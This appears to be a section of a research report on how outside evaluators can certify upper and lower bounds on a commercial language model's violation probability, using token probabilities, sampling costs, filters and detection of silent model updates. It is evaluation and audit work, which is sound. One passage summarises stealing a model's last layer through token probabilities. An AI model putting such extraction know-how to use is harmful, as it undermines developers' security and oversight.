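These details come from the vendors' documentation as of late November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, customers using its main interface can request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each step. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, this works only when the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers, is switched off. OpenAI's two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't allow customers to switch reasoning off.

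An evaluator also can't easily make an OpenAI model continue a response whose beginning she has written. She can add a message in the model's name, but OpenAI treats it as an earlier message, so the model starts a new one.

Documented features don't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the token it had sampled, but the server failed when they asked for two or more alternatives. An evaluator should therefore test a few requests before planning a study around token probabilities.

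Anthropic appears not to return token log-probabilities. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists that field as always empty. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a customer supplies the beginning of a response, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anthropic's *Thinking* adds that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, so customers get either a summary written by a different model or nothing. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 always have reasoning available and determine how much to use.

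| Model | Token probabilities | Text supplied as the start of a response | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | treated as an earlier message | hidden, can't be switched off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | up to 20 per step, without reasoning | treated as an earlier message | hidden, can be switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | none | error | hidden, can't be switched off |

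Whether Google provides token probabilities depends on the interface and the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked which of OpenAI's features work with Gemini, and a reply stated that token probabilities did not. The reply applies only to the interface that imitates OpenAI's. Google's own interface has offered token probabilities for some earlier Gemini models, so an evaluator has to check whether it offers them for the model she wants to test.

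A paying customer therefore gets only text from the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Even if the vendors provided probabilities for the final answer, these would depend on reasoning the customer can't see, so they would not bound p.

### Tree bounds from a partial list

The tree bounds of the previous section do not require a complete list of token probabilities, because the evaluator can count the unlisted probability toward the upper bound. Suresh and colleagues do the same with the probability of the tokens their program discards.

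Suppose a bank asks GPT-6 Luna for a one-word answer on whether to approve a loan, and any answer that begins with "Yes" is a violation. The 20 listed tokens include spellings of "Yes" with a total probability of 0.040. The other listed tokens, none of which can begin "Yes", total 0.957. The remaining 0.003 belongs to unlisted tokens, so the probability p of a violation is between 0.040 and 0.043. This bound takes one request, whereas a 95% confidence interval of the same width would take almost 70,000 sampled answers.

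The unlisted probability builds up in longer responses. If the list leaves out a share u of the probability at every step, the undecided mass after n tokens is at least 1 − (1 − u)^n, unless the response's outcome is decided earlier.

| Unlisted share per step | 16 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An evaluator can recover some of this mass. In the September 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Create a model response*, each position has a separate entry for the token the model drew, so the evaluator also learns the probability of an unlisted token if the model draws it.

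A greater difficulty is that she can't choose which part of the tree to explore. She has to sample responses and use the lists along each one. She needs 1,000 responses on average to reach a beginning with probability 0.001, while a program that can choose the beginning needs only one run of the network.

The lists can still reveal possible violations that were not sampled. Suppose a sampled response contains "The account number is", the probability of reaching that point is 0.6, and the list shows probability 0.002 for a token that would complete a forbidden number. Then p is at least 0.0012, although the sampled response was harmless. An evaluator who saw only text would need about 830 responses on average to see this violation once.

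Upper bounds also need the probability that the response stops where it did. If the interface doesn't report that probability, the evaluator doesn't know the probability of the finished response and can't count the response as acceptable.

### What the evaluator has to trust

These bounds are deterministic only if the reported probabilities are the ones the sampling program uses after applying any temperature or truncation. One user in the *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* thread claimed that OpenAI had fixed top-p at 0.98 for some models. If the interface reported probabilities from before this truncation, each remaining token would be up to 2 percent more likely than reported, and a response of 100 tokens up to 7.5 times more likely. The interface would also report positive probabilities for the removed tokens, whose true probability is zero.

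The bounds remain valid if every reported probability is too low. The evaluator then underestimates the probability of both violating and acceptable responses, so her lower bound is lower than necessary and her upper bound is higher. Only overstated probabilities can make a bound invalid. A vendor that wants to hide the exact values could therefore round them all down without invalidating the bounds.

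The evaluator can partly check the reported probabilities by sampling. A token with a probability of 0.3 should appear in about 300 of 1,000 draws. But 1,000 draws can't reliably distinguish 0.30 from 0.31, and the check is itself statistical.

### What a text-only bound costs

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 responses without a violation give a 95% upper bound of 0.001, and 3 million give a bound of 0.000001. At 1,000 tokens per response, these samples contain 3 million and 3 billion tokens, respectively. The table uses the output prices in Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

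| Model | Price per million output tokens | Bound of 0.001 | Bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $150 | $150,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $120 | $120,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $60 | $60,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $30 | $30,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.50 | from $1.50 | from $1,500 |

OpenAI charges half these rates for Astra if the customer submits requests in batches and waits for the results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same discount for that model.

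Hidden reasoning can cost more than the visible response, because Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens as output even when it returns none of the text. If Opus 5.5 writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token answer, the larger test costs $300,000. A lower effort setting reduces the bill, but p may depend on the setting, so the bound applies only to the setting tested.

Prompts also cost $4 per million input tokens, so 3 million prompts of 500 tokens add $6,000 to the Opus 5.5 test. An agent that starts each case with 50,000 tokens of instructions and documents would add $600,000. If that material is identical every time, Anthropic can store it and charge $0.20 per million tokens to read it again, which reduces the $600,000 to about $30,000.

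These totals assume no violation appears. A test planned to allow one violation needs 4.7 million responses for the same bound, or about $95,000 at the $20 price, excluding the cost of reasoning and input.

The detector can be cheap or take up most of the budget. Claude Haiku 5.5 could read 3 billion tokens for as little as $300, while people spending one minute on each response would need 50,000 hours. If the evaluator instead uses Haiku to choose which responses people check, those people can remove Haiku's false alarms but won't see the violations it missed.

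Time is less of an obstacle. OpenAI limits customers in the lowest tier listed for Astra to a million tokens a minute, so 3 billion tokens take about 50 hours. Customers in the highest tier can send up to 15,000 requests a minute, or 3 million in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

### The model or the product

A commercial interface returns the output of a whole product, which can include filters and more than one model. OpenAI can stop a response because of a content filter or reject a request under its biology policy. Anthropic's safety classifiers on Fable 5.2 can decline a request.

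How the evaluator counts blocked requests depends on her claim. Suppose she sends 3,000 requests, the filter blocks 600, and the other 2,400 produce no violations. If the claim is about the product, a blocked request is an acceptable outcome and the upper bound is 0.001. If the claim is about the model without its filter, any of the 600 might have been a violation. Counting them all as violations gives an upper bound of about 0.21. If she dropped them from the sample, she would bound p only for prompts that pass the filter.

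Customers can also choose to have Anthropic send any request that Fable 5.2 declines to an older model, either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. With this option on, some responses come from the older model, so the resulting bound is valid for the combination but not for Fable 5.2 alone.

Watermarks could make the responses less than fully independent, which would violate an assumption of the Clopper-Pearson method. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* mentions a text watermark, which may be missing if the customer changes the temperature or top-p. Some watermarks use a secret key to help choose each token, so repeated responses to the same prompt can share part of their randomness. Anthropic's may not work this way, but frequent identical passages across long responses would be a warning sign that it does.

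### How a certificate lapses

A bound applies to the version of the model that produced the sample. OpenAI describes a snapshot as a way to lock in a specific version, but the only snapshot it lists for Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. Several older models have dated names, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". Outsiders can't tell from an undated name whether the vendor has changed the model.

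Vendors also retire models and release new ones. OpenAI announced that it would shut down the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on August 10, 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and promised to keep it available for at least a year, but Fable 5.2 was out by late November. A bound on Fable 5.1 still holds for customers who stay with it, but it provides no guarantee for those who switch to Fable 5.2.

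Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for unannounced changes to a model in *Model Equality Testing*. They collect responses from an interface and from a trusted copy of the model, and measure how similar the texts are within each group and between the two. They shuffle the group labels many times to see whether chance alone would produce such a large difference. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of about 77 percent across the alterations they tried. In 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 had a different output distribution from the weights Meta had published.

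Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, so an evaluator can only save an early sample and compare later ones with it. This comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the first sample came from the advertised model.

Passing the test also doesn't preserve the bound. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions give to any set of outcomes, under the same distribution of prompts. Then

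p for the new version ≤ p for the old version + d.

If d is 0.01, a bound of 0.001 rises to 0.011. But an update that changes only 1 percent of responses would affect about two or three in a sample of 250, too few to detect reliably by comparing texts. Ruling out such a small change would take far more responses than repeating the original test would.

Token probabilities allow a more sensitive comparison. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requests a single token and compares its average log-probability over time. In the paper's experiments, this detected changes as small as one step of further training. The method can't monitor Astra or Claude without token probabilities, and it detects that a model has changed but doesn't show whether or how p changed.

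Small numerical differences between runs matter less for sampling than for tree bounds, where they changed a few of Suresh and colleagues' verdicts. In a sample, these differences are part of the randomness, provided the test uses the same mix of hardware and software as deployment. A sample collected in one hour may not represent that mix.

For a bound of 0.001, the simplest remedy is to repeat the test after every announced update and at regular intervals. Each test costs $60 plus the cost of reasoning and detection, which is affordable. At the same prices, each test for a bound of one in a million costs at least $60,000, so frequent updates could make that bound impractical to maintain.

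### Closed to the public and closed to everyone

Developers have the weights of their own models, so the limits of the commercial interface do not apply to them. They can read every token probability, have the model continue any prefix, and keep a copy of each version.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues argue that sampling gives "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". They repeat the objections to weight-based analysis from their bias study and add that new architectures appear too quickly to build a verifier for each one. All of these objections except lack of access also apply to a developer, so publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra would not make a weight-based bound feasible.

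However, the argument doesn't apply to tree bounds, which need only token probabilities. Chaudhary and colleagues use tree bounds themselves in *Lumos*. For a short response without reasoning, a model's developer could compute deterministic bounds that its customers can't.

### What outside evaluators can see

As noted in the first section, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often have only black-box access. Special access programmes don't necessarily change this. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. Mythos has the same restrictions on reasoning and on supplying the beginning of a response, so although verified customers can ask for more, they get no additional information for calculating a bound.

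Developers let government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who can read token probabilities can compute tree bounds, but one who can only read internal documents and sample text still has to rely on confidence bounds.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its interface or by other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover token probabilities. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses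 access.

### The dispute over wider access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside the model. With the weights, they can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, inspect activations, and train the model further to see whether it has abilities that don't normally show. The paper also argues that auditors should have information about the training data, methods and internal test results.

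For violation probabilities, this access is most useful for proving that rare failures exist. Nazeri and colleagues' guided search and Angell and colleagues' steering method both depend on it, but neither gives an upper bound, so neither can be used to show that a model is safe.

Developers have security reasons to limit access to their models. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its filters, and the developer can't recall the copy. Even token probabilities can leak information about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They used token probabilities and a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Anthropic says it returns summaries of its models' reasoning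 instead of the raw text to prevent misuse.

These objections apply most strongly to giving every customer the same access. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through restricted interfaces or in secure facilities, under legal agreements, so that the weights never leave the developer's control. A tree search fits this arrangement well because the evaluator can send her program and detector to the developer, run them alongside the model, and take away only the two bounds. She must trust that the developer ran her program on the deployed version. She could detect a large discrepancy by comparing samples from the public interface with the reported bounds, but not a small one.

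### Obstacles that remain with full access

Full access to a model doesn't reduce the number of possible responses. Suresh and colleagues had all the token probabilities of the models they tested, but their program often ran out of budget on coding prompts with responses of at most 32 tokens. GPT-6 Astra can produce 128,000 tokens in one response, including its reasoning. Even an evaluator with the weights would have to sample that reasoning, so the overall result would be a confidence bound.

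Agents add randomness from outside the model. When an agent reads a web page or runs a program, its next token depends on the result, and the weights contain no information about how likely each result is. The evaluator has to specify a distribution for these results or sample them from a test environment. She still needs a detector, and for properties that require judgement, the detector makes the same errors whether or not she has the weights.

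Of the things a developer has, its record of real prompts would help most with an upper bound. An outsider has to guess what customers send, but the developer can draw 3,000 prompts at random from recent traffic. If a detector finds no violations in the product's responses to them, then p was below 0.001 for that traffic at 95% confidence, assuming the detector made no errors. Privacy may prevent the evaluator from reading the prompts, but the developer could run her detector on the responses and report the number of violations. She would not need the weights, but she would need to verify that the prompts were a random sample.
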